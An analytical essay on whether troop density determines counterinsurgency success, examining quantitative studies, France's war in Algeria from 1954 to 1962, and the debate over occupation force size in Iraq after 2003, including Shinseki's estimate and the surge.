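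The researchers who met in 2009 recommended comparing places within a single war, which holds many of these influences steady. Kneece and colleagues compared three Iraqi cities in 2005 and 2006. Attacks increased in Ramadi, which had 7 American and Iraqi personnel per 1,000 residents. They fell by more than 70 percent in Al Qaim, which had 16, and by 54 percent in Tal Afar, which had 29. The largest drop was therefore not in the city with the most personnel per resident. Three cities are far too few to establish a rule, and here too commanders chose where to send their battalions.

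### Armies that stay in their vehicles

What soldiers do may matter as much as how many there are. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but became steadily less likely to do so in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson, the political scientists who had compiled Friedman's list of wars, tried to explain this change in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009). Using their full list of 286 insurgencies, they argued that the main cause was mechanisation, the growing reliance of armies on vehicles after the First World War.

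Their explanation is based on the identification problem. A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply, so it brings them in from outside and has less reason to deal with the people nearby. Its soldiers live on large, isolated bases and leave them inside armoured vehicles, which protect them but also keep them away from anyone who might tell them who the insurgents are. Without names, soldiers must either punish whole villages or leave the insurgents alone. On this account, adding thousands of soldiers who rarely talk to residents would do little to improve control, which might help explain why Friedman found such a small effect.

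Mehrl (2023) tested part of this argument in *Rage and the Machines*. He reasoned that if mechanised armies lack information, they should kill more civilians, because they cannot tell civilians from insurgents. He compared armed conflicts between 1989 and 2016 using the number of armoured fighting vehicles per 100 ground soldiers, and followed each conflict over time so that fixed features such as terrain would not distort the result. He found that governments with more mechanised armies did not deliberately kill more civilians, but the rebels fighting them did.

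Mehrl thinks armoured vehicles cut an army off from information but also make it better at fighting. In his account, civilians tend to side with whoever looks likely to win, so a stronger army has less need to coerce them. Rebels who are losing support and supplies then turn to coercion themselves. If the two effects of armoured vehicles roughly cancel out for the government, its killings would show no overall change. His results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the loss of information was always small.

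The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* goes further and links American armoured units to lower rates of civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. It suggests this is because a crew behind armour has more time to decide whether to shoot. The finding counts against the view that armoured units are bound to be indiscriminate, but neither Mehrl's test nor this one measured who won. There is more support for the claim that mechanised armies lose more often. Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser concluded in 2017 that mechanisation made campaigns longer and less successful.

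Other twentieth-century changes, including the spread of anti-colonial nationalism, could explain some of the pattern. The armies with the most vehicles also tend to come from rich countries and fight far from home, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the vehicles from the effect of being foreign. Kneece and colleagues found that forces with a large contingent from a developed country were more likely to lose. They suggested that such countries often send combat troops only after other kinds of help have failed, which is the selection problem again, and that residents may see the troops as occupiers.

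### What a planner can promise

More security personnel per inhabitant probably help a ruler facing an insurgency, especially if they are where the fighting is, but a planner could not name a number that would guarantee control. If the insurgency spans a country of 30 million people, the ruler would need 480,000 personnel for an even chance of avoiding defeat and 1.2 million for a three-in-four chance, according to the curve that Kneece and colleagues fitted. In Friedman's model, going from 150,000 to 2.4 million personnel in the same country adds less than 15 percentage points to the chance of winning outright.

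Kneece and colleagues scored three armies as losers even though they had more than 50 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The Philippine government defeated the communist-led Huk rebels in the 1950s with 16 per 1,000, after its defence secretary, Ramon Magsaysay, introduced wide-ranging reforms to win over the population.

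## Algeria, 1954 to 1962

The Algerian War began on 1 November 1954, when a new independence movement, the National Liberation Front (FLN), attacked French targets across the country. By 1960 France had about 59 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, more than three times the density with which the Philippine government beat the Huks. By then French forces had closed the borders, broken up the larger rebel units and hired several times as many Algerians as the FLN had fighters. The war nonetheless ended with a ceasefire on 19 March 1962, and Algeria became independent that July.

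### The colonial order

French troops took Algiers in 1830, and the French constitution of 1848 declared Algeria part of France. Settlers came from France, Spain, Italy and Malta, and by the 1950s about a million Europeans lived among some nine million Muslims. For decades a separate legal code set penalties for Muslims alone. According to Le Monde (2004), France conscripted Muslims from 1912 but gave them no seats in parliament until 1946, while the settlers elected six deputies and three senators. In 1954 only one child in ten went to school.

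The political scientist Elsenhans (2014) argues in *Guerre française en Algérie* that Algeria's economy left France without anyone who wanted a compromise. In other colonies, large companies could expect to go on trading under a nationalist government, so they had a reason to press for a deal. Algeria's main exports were wine and wheat, which sold at protected prices in France, and the settlers' position depended on land taken from Algerians. On the Algerian side, the FLN had by mid-1955 brought together almost every political force apart from some followers of the older nationalist Messali Hadj. It also eliminated people who offered to negotiate without its consent.

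### Half a million soldiers

The FLN's armed wing, the National Liberation Army (ALN), started with about 400 regular fighters and had around 18,000 by February 1957. France sent few reinforcements at first, then began shipping conscripts in large numbers in 1956.

| Date | French army | Armed auxiliaries | Total per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1954 | 58,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| January 1956 | 181,000 | 4,300 | 19 |
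| Late 1956 | 405,000 | 24,000 | 43 |
| 1960 | 470,000 | 120,000 | 59 |

The last column assumes a round ten million inhabitants throughout. The count of auxiliaries is the least certain. In *Les supplétifs Algériens dans l'armée française pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, Ageron (1995) found that one army office had 91,717 on its books in January 1961, while others reported more than 120,000. The table leaves out the police and the territorial units, in which local men, nearly all of them settlers, served a few days a month, according to Bercovici (2024). The territorial units had 66,500 men at the end of 1958.

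French intelligence counted 28,000 ALN fighters inside Algeria in January 1960 and 22,000 that August, so France had between 21 and 27 people in uniform per fighter. In the Dupuy Institute's data, governments with more than ten per insurgent nearly always won. Algeria fits better with Friedman's finding that forces of 40 to 75 per 1,000 inhabitants, many of them colonial, did worse than expected.

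### The grid of garrisons

Most of the soldiers stood guard. Under a system called *quadrillage*, the army divided the country into sectors and gave each one a permanent garrison to suppress rebels there. According to the Japanese defence researcher Tachikawa, the system used more than 300,000 men, with about 90 percent in static garrisons of 60 to 100 and the rest in a mobile reserve. That works out at between 2,700 and 4,500 garrisons, or one for every 2,000 to 3,300 Muslims.

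The garrison system grew out of decrees in the spring of 1956, which split Algeria into three kinds of zone. Weapons and Warfare's *The Battle on the Frontiers* describes elite mobile troops hunting guerrillas in the zones of operation, while conscripts and reservists protected the towns and good farmland of the pacification zones. The third kind of zone was forbidden to civilians. General Raoul Salan extended the garrisons across the country in late 1957. The American reference series Country Studies reports that FLN attacks fell sharply, but the garrisons tied down the troops who manned them.

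David Galula, a French captain whose books later shaped American doctrine, ran one small square of this grid from 1956 to 1958. He is best known for *Counterinsurgency Warfare*, but Hudson Institute's *Native Son* describes his report for RAND, which stayed classified until 2005, as more useful to soldiers. Galula commanded about 150 men in an area of roughly four kilometres by four, with some 13,000 inhabitants, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. He split the company into small outposts in the villages. He had 11.5 soldiers per 1,000 people, close to McGrath's average, and more than nine per square kilometre, over four times what Lawrence thought the Turks needed.

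At Galula's ratio, fewer than 700 companies, or about 104,000 soldiers, could have covered all nine million Muslims. France had several times that many soldiers. But Galula's villages lay close together, and his company did not have to guard a port, a railway or a frontier. In his RAND report, *Pacification in Algeria, 1956-1958*, he recalls that the rebels had been close to winning before the sudden French build-up of 1956, after which both sides fought for the population's support. He thought his experience confirmed five principles of counterinsurgency. His account is careful, but he was assessing his own work in one small mountain area, so it is better evidence of what a company could do in two years than of how long the results would last.

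### Closing the borders

Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956, and the ALN trained and armed men in both. France responded by building fortified lines along the two frontiers. The best known, the Morice Line, came into service in September 1957. The French colonel Noulens, in *The French Army’s ability to adapt*, describes a fence 2.5 metres high that ran for 280 km, some 20 to 30 km from the Tunisian border on the Algerian side. Its builders expected some people to get through, so the fence signalled where somebody had cut or lifted the wire, and mobile troops could hurry to the spot. The French also used mines, radar, dogs and patrols along the line.

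The ALN tried to break through the lines between January and May 1958 and lost about 2,400 men, against 279 killed on the French side. Four French senators toured the lines in September 1961. Their *Rapport d'information* (Ganeval, de La Vasselais and colleagues, 1961) gives an example of how hard the lines had become to cross. In an attack that summer, 300 men crossed the first line from Morocco, and the French killed or captured 285 of them at once. The other 15 got past the second line, but only one reached the interior.

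The barriers required fewer soldiers than patrolling hundreds of kilometres of open hills, but still a great many. In the army corps at Oran, in the west, 23 of the 65 groups of units guarded the barrier. If the groups were of similar size, that was about 42,000 soldiers facing some 8,000 ALN men in Morocco. The senators thought comparing the two numbers was pointless, because the attackers chose the time and place while the French had to watch constantly. Some of the conscripts they met had been on guard there for eighteen months without a break. Keeping men in place spared France the large reserve needed for six-month tours, but it took up a good part of each conscript's youth.

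### Resettlement camps

The French army moved more than two million Algerians, over a fifth of the Muslim population, into camps and destroyed more than 8,000 villages. Clearing the hills deprived the ALN of food, shelter and recruits. It also gave the army a crude way to tell insurgents from civilians, since soldiers could treat anyone still living in the forbidden zones as an enemy.

Resettlement also saved a lot of labour in principle. Guarding those 8,000 villages with posts of only ten men each would have taken 80,000 men. The actual saving was smaller, because France had never garrisoned most of the villages and the camps needed guards, housing and food for people who had lost their fields and could not feed themselves. The senators, who admired the policy, wrote that officers had set up small workshops to provide the displaced with a bare minimum until peace returned.

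The camps made it harder for the ALN to live off the population, but they also gave two million people a strong reason to want the French to leave. The Algerian historian Daho Djerbal concluded from the fighting in the north-east that resettlement and the harsh treatment of suspected supporters turned much of the population against France.

### The SAS officers

The French ran the countryside largely through the Specialised Administrative Sections (SAS), which they set up in 1955. An officer led each section, assisted by two or three sergeants and a guard of Algerians called *mokhaznis*. By the end of 1960 there were 697 sections, including those in the towns, and nearly 20,000 guards. The French staff therefore numbered fewer than 3,000, and there was one section for about every 13,000 Muslims.

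Officers of the Sections Administratives Spécialisées (SAS) settled quarrels, laid out gardens and roads, and arranged for army doctors to hold free clinics. Conscripts with enough education taught primary classes. The officers also recruited auxiliaries and collected intelligence, and Elsenhans sees the SAS chief as combining reward and coercion in one man. In many districts the section was the first regular contact people had with the state. The sections were probably the most productive part of the system, given how few Frenchmen they used.

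The sections relied heavily on the rest of the army, however. The French government ordered that civil administrators replace the officers by January 1962. Many officers told Ganeval and his fellow senators that they would quit if they were replaced, and there were no civilian doctors or teachers to take over from the conscripts. The senators expected many sections to close and warned that the thousands of people who visited them every day would then lose their free medical care.

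### Algerians on the French side

Besides the mokhaznis, the auxiliaries included mobile rural police, village self-defence groups and the *harkis*. The name "harki" came from a word for a military expedition, and people later used it for all the auxiliaries. Strictly speaking, a harki was a day labourer whom the army hired to fight. The army had 2,186 harkis in January 1957, about 28,000 two years later and roughly 60,000 in 1960.

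In Ageron's judgement, a small minority of harkis joined out of French patriotism, and most were poor men without work. Some wanted revenge or protection after the FLN had killed relatives or local notables, and others joined because French soldiers or police threatened them. A harki earned about 25,000 old francs a month, a third of a French second lieutenant's pay, and could support a family on it. In 1960 some harkis said "We are workers and nothing more" and refused even to report the presence of ALN fighters.

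Unlike French conscripts, the harkis knew the country and its people, and Noulens credits them with very good results as trackers. But French commanders never fully trusted them. The army's own review recommended constant surveillance, locked or chained weapons, Europeans in every guard post and a French security sergeant in each unit. French soldiers were also supposed to make up 60 to 75 percent of the commandos that hunted guerrillas. Adding a harki therefore reduced the number of French soldiers needed by less than one.

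The French had reason to guard against disloyalty among the Algerians they armed. In 1957 they armed a former nationalist named Belhadj, who raised a force of 1,400 men posing as ALN fighters. When his soldiers found out they were working for the French, they killed him and nearly all of them joined the real ALN. French military security believed that most harki units had been paying the FLN regular contributions since 1958 or 1959, and in 1961 it uncovered 322 cases of collusion involving 1,014 Muslim soldiers and auxiliaries.

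Open desertion was rarer. The army recorded 1,155 desertions by Muslim soldiers and auxiliaries in 1960, 1,650 in 1961 and 1,538 in the first three months of 1962. These totals exclude many men who resigned, as harkis could at any time, and units that the army dissolved before they could change sides.

The village self-defence groups were the least useful. At their peak in 1960 they had about 62,000 members, fewer than half of them armed, and the general staff credited them with killing ten rebels in a year. The army took back many of their rifles in 1961, and the number of villages with a group fell from 2,065 to 1,140 within a year.

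The reliability of Algerian recruits depended heavily on how the army chose them. Some small hunting commandos under the gendarmerie, which had more French sergeants than ordinary harki units, recorded only three desertions in over a year. Colonel Georges Buis trusted only three or four of the roughly thirty harki units under his command. General Parlange wanted to raise harki units only where local conditions were right, but the high command wanted Algerians in uniform everywhere, partly to show that the population was on its side. *The Contre-Maquisards of Algiers* (Grau, 2019) found that French recruiting in the district south of Algiers stirred up tensions between communities that the French then could not contain.

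General Maurice Challe, who took command at the end of 1958, hoped to build a "party of France" around the auxiliaries, but it never got started. In March 1962 the army offered 28,395 harkis a choice of enlisting, taking a six-month civilian contract, or going home with a bonus. More than 82 percent took the bonus and about 6 percent enlisted.

### Algiers and torture

In the autumn of 1956 the FLN began a campaign of bombings and shootings in Algiers. In January 1957 the French authorities gave General Jacques Massu and the 4,600 soldiers of his 10th Parachute Division civil and military powers in the city. With other troops and police, the French had about 9,500 people against an FLN network of perhaps 5,000. Within three months the division had killed more than 200 rebels and arrested 1,800, according to Small Wars Journal.

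The paratroopers tortured prisoners systematically. A single name could save weeks of searching for bombers in a crowded city and lead to more arrests. It is hard to say how much the torture contributed, because the division also made mass arrests, registered residents block by block and ran informers. The attacks resumed after the first round of arrests. Colonel Yves Godard then ran a second campaign, relying mainly on infiltration and false information, that destroyed what remained of the network by October 1957.

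The army had succeeded in Algiers with relatively few men, but its use of torture there caused political trouble in France. The government already had evidence of widespread torture in the summer of 1956. Elsenhans argues that most of the public tolerated such methods while it expected a quick victory. As that hope faded, soldiers' testimony reached a larger audience, and criticising torture became a way to question the war itself. The outcry also made it harder for the army to extend its emergency powers to mainland France, where Algerian workers were funding the FLN.

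### The Challe Plan

Challe thought too many soldiers were waiting instead of hunting insurgents. From February 1959 he gathered about 15,000 professional troops and sent them through the mountains one region at a time, using helicopters to lift them onto the ridges. Hunting commandos then stayed behind to track the survivors, while the local garrisons occupied the ground and recruited from the villages. The plan needed the existing grid and 30,000 more harkis, so it freed few soldiers for other work.

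It succeeded militarily. The ALN's larger units broke up, and a leader in the region around Algiers accused the FLN leadership abroad of deliberately withholding weapons from his men. Ganeval and colleagues judged that the army had practically achieved its aims by the end of 1960. In the Constantine region, opposite Tunisia, they put the armed bands at only 2,600 men by September 1961, scattered in groups of 15 to 40. But they also counted 6,500 people who fed and sheltered the bands and about 12,000 in the FLN's political organisation. Counting them all as insurgents brings the total to about 21,100, most of whom did not need to carry a rifle.

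A halt in operations in 1961 came close to being a test of the French system. On 20 May, as peace talks opened at Évian, Paris ordered the army to stop offensive operations and released large numbers of internees. The halt lasted 80 days. Former prisoners rebuilt the FLN's networks, the French almost stopped capturing weapons, and crowds demonstrated in the big cities on 5 July. In the Constantine region, weekly desertions rose from an average of 8 to 24.

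France was withdrawing troops at the same time. The number of groups of units on garrison duty in the Oran corps fell from 47 to 33, and its commanders closed many small posts. Even after seven years of effort, France could not keep the peace with fewer soldiers, and the senators warned that the cuts would make it easier for the rebels to get a hold on the population.

The senators were arguing against further troop cuts, and the cuts were not the only possible cause of the desertions. Everyone in Algeria knew that France was negotiating, so a harki who deserted that June might have been reacting to the news from Évian rather than to thinner patrols. A French general had predicted in 1959 that the auxiliaries would abandon France at the first sign of hesitation. Control depended both on the troops present and on a general belief that they would still be there in ten years.

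### Why France left

Keeping up that belief required steady French support, and that support was running out. According to *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie 1954-1962*, nearly two million soldiers, including most of the young men liable for service, crossed the Mediterranean between 1955 and 1962. Then the small generations born around the Second World War reached military age. To fill the ranks, the government began ending student deferments in the autumn of 1959, and the student movement turned against the war.

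The war also strained France's budget. In 1956 the Socialist-led government tried to pay for economic expansion, better social benefits and a bigger war at once, and accepted inflation and trade deficits because it expected the fighting to be short. From 1957 every government had to rebalance the budget, so workers, farmers and minor officials could see what the war was costing them. Auxiliaries were cheap individually, but 60,000 harkis at 25,000 old francs a month cost 18 billion a year. By 1961 the army's vehicles were worn out, its two main corps were short of 1,000 lorries, and budget cuts had eliminated 7,000 harki posts. The war took money from the modern army and nuclear weapons that President Charles de Gaulle wanted.

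France depended on American support and could not ignore world opinion the way the superpowers sometimes did. The FLN took its case to the United Nations, and several French allies, including the United States, moved from backing France to abstaining. The war embarrassed friendly leaders in France's other African territories, who had to oppose it to hold off more radical rivals. *De Gaulle, the 'Anglo-Saxons,' and the Algerian War* argues that de Gaulle originally hoped, from 1958, that a reformed relationship with Algeria would become the basis for French leadership in Europe and equality with Britain and the United States.

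In September 1959 de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination. When he toured the country in December 1960, Muslim crowds marched through Algiers and other cities under FLN flags. The paratroopers had destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers three years earlier, and the ALN in the mountains was at its weakest, so the marches were a sign of what people wanted when no one was forcing them at gunpoint to choose a side. That month the United Nations recognised Algeria's right to independence.

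The people who most wanted to keep Algeria French also weakened France's hold on it. A revolt by settlers and soldiers in May 1958 brought down the Fourth Republic and returned de Gaulle to power. After settlers put up barricades in Algiers in January 1960, he dissolved the territorial units. In April 1961 Challe, by then retired, joined Salan and two other generals in seizing Algiers. Their coup collapsed within days, and the government disbanded some of the regiments involved, which had belonged to the scarce mobile reserve. Salan went on to lead the Secret Army Organisation, a settler and military underground that bombed and shot people in Algeria and France to try to prevent independence.

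The two sides signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962. In France, 91 percent of voters approved them, and in Algeria more than 99 percent chose independence. About 900,000 Europeans left Algeria within months.

The accords promised that nobody would suffer for having served France, but they did not protect the harkis. On 16 May the minister for Algerian affairs, Louis Joxe, forbade individual efforts to settle French Muslims in France, in a secret telegram that the veterans' group FARAC has reprinted. Some officers disobeyed, and around 90,000 harkis and relatives got out. FLN members and mobs murdered many of those who stayed. Estimates of the number killed range from about 10,000 to 150,000.

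The toll of the whole war is just as disputed. Estimates of the Algerian dead range from 400,000 to 1.5 million. Hoggar's *French Colonial Massacres* (1999), a partisan Algerian work, gives the higher figure, a sixth of the population. France officially recorded 15,583 members of its forces killed in action, including Algerians. Other totals reach about 25,600, presumably because they include deaths from accidents and disease.

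### Whether France had won

Many French officers, and some historians since, have held that the army won the war and politicians gave up the victory. They can point to the barriers, the shattered ALN units and the low desertion rates of 1960. A more moderate version accepts the military success but holds that the war was decided at the United Nations and in world opinion, where the FLN outmanoeuvred France. The political scientist Gil Merom argues that France had the means to keep fighting and that domestic politics stopped it. The historian Matthew Connelly puts more weight on de Gaulle's conclusion that an empire no longer made France stronger.

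Elsenhans rejects the idea of a French victory. He argues that France could destroy the FLN's organisation in a district, but that the result was reversible as long as Algerians could decide for themselves what they wanted. He also finds the army's case contradictory, because its officers boasted that they had more Algerians in uniform than the FLN had ever had fighters, yet blamed FLN terror for the population's failure to side with France. If France had the larger force and most Algerians were willing to side with it, protecting them should not have been so hard.

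A small force can terrorize people too, as it did in the villages of South Vietnam, so this argument is not conclusive by itself. But the events of 1961 support it. The army had won in the sense that the ALN could not drive it out. Maintaining that victory took nearly 600,000 people, and France had no date at which it could start sending them home. A decision to give it up was therefore bound to look like betrayal to the officers who had won it.

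Many Muslims did not comply with French orders even while the soldiers were there. Muslims were subject to conscription throughout the war, and Ageron found that about half of those called up between 1955 and 1961 failed to report. For the class of 1961, after the camps, the barriers and the Challe Plan, the proportion was 62.6 percent.

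## Iraq after 2003 and the Shinseki estimate

Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials argued in public about how many soldiers the occupation would need, whereas French governments had found out the number for Algeria by sending more each year. On 25 February 2003, about three weeks before the war, the heads of the four armed services appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2003) at a hearing on the next year's defence budget. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who had voted against authorising the war, asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how large a force the Army would need to occupy Iraq after winning.

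Shinseki tried to leave the number to the commanders in the region. When Levin pressed him for a range, he said the figure was probably "what's been mobilized to this point", which he put at "several hundred thousand soldiers". *Paul Wolfowitz's Happy Talk Five Years On* (2008), a page by Senate Democrats, quotes more of his answer, including his reasons. He said that Iraq was large, that ethnic tensions could lead to other problems, and that the occupiers would have to keep the country safe while making sure people had food and water.

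### The Pentagon's reply

Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called predictions of several hundred thousand American troops "wildly off the mark". His first reason, in the House Budget Committee (2003) transcript, was that it was "hard to conceive" that stabilising Iraq would take more forces than defeating its army. In Algeria, though, France had no enemy army to defeat when the war began and still ended up with nearly 600,000 people under arms.

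Wolfowitz then pointed to northern Iraq, which had stayed reasonably stable since 1991 without any American ground troops. The comparison was weak because the Kurds there had their own government and militias and wanted American protection from Saddam Hussein, so the United States had not needed to control the population.

He also expected Iraq to be easier than the Balkans. He said that Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another as they had in Bosnia, and that Saddam's regime had killed people of every group. He thought other countries, even France, would probably help with reconstruction, and that Iraqis could supply much of the manpower themselves. He was "reasonably certain" that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators, a view he based on what Iraqi-Americans in Detroit had told him a week earlier.

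Wolfowitz insisted that nobody could predict what Iraq would require and refused to give his own estimate, but he ruled out Shinseki's. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, did much the same at a news conference that day. Schmitt (2003) reported in *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* that Pentagon officials had in mind about 100,000 American troops, with tens of thousands more from allies.

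### What Shinseki meant and why he left

It is misleading to say that Shinseki demanded more American troops or that he lost his job for it, though many people later remembered the exchange that way.

Levin had asked about the Army, so Shinseki was presumably thinking mostly of American soldiers. But he did not say so, and according to The Independent he added that "assistance from friends and allies would be helpful". Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld attached the words "U.S. troops" and "U.S. forces" to the estimate when they rejected it.

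It is also unclear how many troops Shinseki meant. Dawn reported at the time that the military expected to have roughly 250,000 personnel available for the war. Di Rita (2008), in *Eric Shinseki has chance to right a wrong*, took Shinseki's "several hundred thousand" to mean 300,000, and said that as many as 400,000 had been in the pipeline. Brookings' *History will credit Shinseki* reads the estimate as a rule of thumb that keeping the peace would take as many forces as winning the battle.

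That last reading may explain an odd remark by Rumsfeld. AlterNet's *Rumsfeld blames the generals for poor pre war planning* (2008) quotes a 2006 briefing in which he said Shinseki had turned out to be right, because commanders wanted roughly as many troops for the occupation as for the invasion. By this standard, the occupation force was already about the right size. Di Rita, a former aide to Rumsfeld, argued that Shinseki was wrong, because the United States never had anything like 300,000 troops in Iraq, but the number of troops a government sends doesn't show how many it needed.

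Shinseki had not campaigned for a bigger force. Di Rita writes that President Bush asked each of the service chiefs whether the war plan was adequate, and all said it was. HuffPost's *Unknown Unknowns* repeats a similar account from Jamie McIntyre, a CNN Pentagon reporter who heard it from two senior generals. McIntyre also describes a memo that Shinseki wrote to Rumsfeld on leaving in June 2003. In it, Shinseki said that there was no "right" answer and that he had given a large, open-ended number to keep as much flexibility as possible. Di Rita and McIntyre were both hostile witnesses, but neither Shinseki's testimony nor his later public silence contradicts them.

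Shinseki retired on schedule on 11 June 2003, and the administration did not dismiss him. In the 2004 presidential debates, John Kerry said it had retired him for giving his estimate. FactCheck.org's *Distortions Galore at Second Presidential Debate* replied that the Washington Times had reported the choice of his successor in April 2002, ten months before the hearing. Shinseki had clashed with Rumsfeld over other matters, and Time's *JOHN KERRY ON …* blames Rumsfeld's allies for leaking the choice, which made him a lame duck for more than a year. The public rebuke came long after the leak.

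### The other estimates

In 1999, four years before the US invaded Iraq, General Anthony Zinni, who led US Central Command, held a war game called Desert Crossing to examine what might follow Saddam's fall. According to the Hoover Institution, the main seminar ran from 28 to 30 June and had more than 70 participants, including diplomats and intelligence officials. They foresaw factions killing their rivals, a country splitting along religious or ethnic lines, and a new government that might look weak or subservient to foreigners.

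*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) traces the 400,000-troop estimate for Iraq to Zinni's later description of his own invasion plan, though people often attribute the estimate to the war game. Zinni said his plan called for 240,000 more troops than Rumsfeld approved. He wanted to "flood the towns and villages" because he expected security to be the first problem. His successor, Tommy Franks, started from a plan for 385,000 and ended with a much smaller force.

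Quinlivan's ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants gave 500,000 troops for Iraq. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a RAND comparison of seven occupations, projected that Iraq would need 526,000 foreign troops through 2005 at Kosovo's level and 258,000 at Bosnia's. The Bosnian figure is lower partly because the NATO force there shrank quickly. According to the Wilson Center's *Iraq through the Lens of Bosnia and Kosovo* (2003), that force started with 60,000 troops in a country about an eighth the size of Iraq. Scaled up to Iraq, that would be 480,000 troops, close to Quinlivan's total.

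These large figures were unusual. An article in The American Interest found that most experts who offered a number in early 2003 gave figures much closer to the Pentagon's. Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the Army War College suggested about 100,000. Scott Feil, a retired colonel with peacekeeping experience, gave the Senate a figure of 75,000. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research group in Washington, thought 20,000 to 90,000 reasonable, while Philip Gordon and Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings said 100,000 to 200,000.

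The table divides each figure by 25 million people.

| Estimate | Troops | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | 20,000–90,000 | 0.8–3.6 |
| Feil | 75,000 | 3 |
| Crane and Terrill | about 100,000 | 4 |
| Gordon and O'Hanlon | 100,000–200,000 | 4–8 |
| Dobbins and colleagues, Bosnia level | 258,000 | 10 |
| Shinseki, if he meant 300,000 | 300,000 | 12 |
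| Zinni's invasion plan | 400,000 | 16 |
| Quinlivan | 500,000 | 20 |
| Dobbins and colleagues, Kosovo level | 526,000 | 21 |
| **Foreign troops in Iraq, late 2003** | **151,000** | **6** |

The last row comes from The Wilson Quarterly's *A Formula for Iraq*, which counted 130,000 American troops and 21,000 others. The American total varied between 115,000 and 171,000 over the first five years, so foreign troops never came near 10 per 1,000.

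The highest estimate is 26 times the lowest, mainly because nobody had worked out in detail what the troops would do. The experts reasoned from whichever occupation they knew best. Shinseki had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia, whereas Wolfowitz had recently seen the Taliban government fall in Afghanistan, where there was less than one foreign soldier per 1,000 people. According to The American Interest's article, the ratio in Germany just after the Second World War would have required 2.6 million soldiers in Iraq, and the ratio in Japan only about 150,000.

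### What happened without enough troops

Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003, and looters raided most of its ministries, as well as hospitals and the national museum. American soldiers guarded the oil ministry but stood by in many other places. They were short of men, and few had orders to act as police. The looters took or burned the files, furniture and wiring that the occupiers needed to run the country. Many Iraqis concluded that the Americans could not keep order or did not care to.

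The Iraqi army had left hundreds of thousands of tons of munitions in depots across the country. The Americans had too few troops to guard them all, and insurgents later turned stolen artillery shells into roadside bombs. More than 300 tons of high explosive went missing from one complex, Al Qaqaa, around the time of the invasion.

Iraq also has about 3,600 km of land borders, which the coalition left largely open. Foreign volunteers, including many suicide bombers, came in through Syria. Closing the borders would have taken many soldiers. France had needed tens of thousands to guard the barriers on Algeria's frontiers.

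Over the next two years the Americans repeatedly took towns that they did not have enough troops to hold. They cleared Tal Afar, near the Syrian border, in September 2004 and then withdrew most of their troops. Insurgents came back, and the Americans had to take the town again a year later. When the Americans gathered forces to storm Fallujah in November 2004, insurgents overran police stations in Mosul, where a single brigade had replaced a division earlier that year. Most of the city's police deserted.

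The American regiment that retook Tal Afar in 2005 stayed, and attacks there fell by more than half. This fits the view that the problem was a shortage of troops. But the regiment's commander, H. R. McMaster, also put small outposts inside the town and worked to bring its Sunni and Shia leaders together.

A RAND study for the Army, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, said the disorder after Saddam's fall had "enabled the insurgency to take root". It attributed this to two assumptions among senior officials: that a small force would be enough once Saddam had gone, and that it would not have to act as an occupier. Planners who expect to leave within months have little reason to decide who will guard each depot.

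### Sending the Iraqi army home

The shortage of foreign troops would have mattered less if more Iraqis had been working for the coalition. Wolfowitz had expected Iraqis to supply manpower. American planners had assumed that the Iraqi army would surrender in whole units and that officials would keep working. Instead, most soldiers deserted before the Americans reached them, and many officials went home.

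Paul Bremer, who took charge of the occupation in May 2003, made both losses much harder to reverse. His first order, on 16 May, removed senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from government jobs and barred ordinary full members from the top levels of every ministry. As a result, the state lost tens of thousands of employees, including experienced administrators and many teachers. A week later his second order dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the intelligence services.

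On paper, Iraq's armed forces had about 385,000 members, or 15 for every 1,000 Iraqis. Adding all of them to the 151,000 foreign troops would have brought the density to 21 per 1,000, slightly above Quinlivan's threshold. But a force that size was not available. Many of the men were conscripts who hated the army, looters had wrecked their barracks, and Shia and Kurdish leaders would have objected to Saddam's mostly Sunni officers returning in uniform. Still, if a third of the men had come back and proved reliable, they would have added about 128,000 troops, nearly as many as the Americans then had in Iraq.

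Bremer argued that he had only recognised that the army no longer existed. That is a fair description of April, but before the order American officers had been talking to Iraqi commanders about recalling some units. The order also took away the pay and status of hundreds of thousands of men with military training. After protests the coalition began paying stipends to most former soldiers, but by then some had joined the insurgency.

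These decisions make it hard to judge Shinseki's estimate by what happened. He gave it before anyone knew that the occupiers would start with almost no Iraqi forces. More foreign troops could have guarded depots and ministries in April, but they could not have replaced Iraqis who knew which of their neighbours were making bombs.

### The surge and the Sons of Iraq

By late 2006 Sunni insurgents and Shia militias were fighting a civil war, and American leaders disagreed about whether more troops would help. In November General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, told the Senate he agreed with Shinseki that the coalition should have had more international, American and Iraqi forces immediately after the invasion, The Honolulu Advertiser reported. But he opposed sending more American troops at that point because he thought they would discourage Iraqis from taking responsibility.

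In the summer of 2006 the Americans moved 10,000 extra soldiers and thousands of Iraqi troops into Baghdad, but violence there got worse. Krause, in his essay for the MIT Center for International Studies, noted that the next plan involved similar numbers of troops and doubted that it could hold all the key parts of the city.

Bush announced that plan, which became known as the surge, in January 2007. It added about 30,000 American troops to the 132,000 already in Iraq by the Center for Public Integrity's count, or 152,000 by Krause's. The increase came to only about one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants across the country. Most of the added troops went to Baghdad and the surrounding area. If all of them had gone to the capital, which had roughly six million people, they would have added five per 1,000. General David Petraeus, the new commander, also moved many soldiers from large bases into small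 posts in the neighbourhoods.

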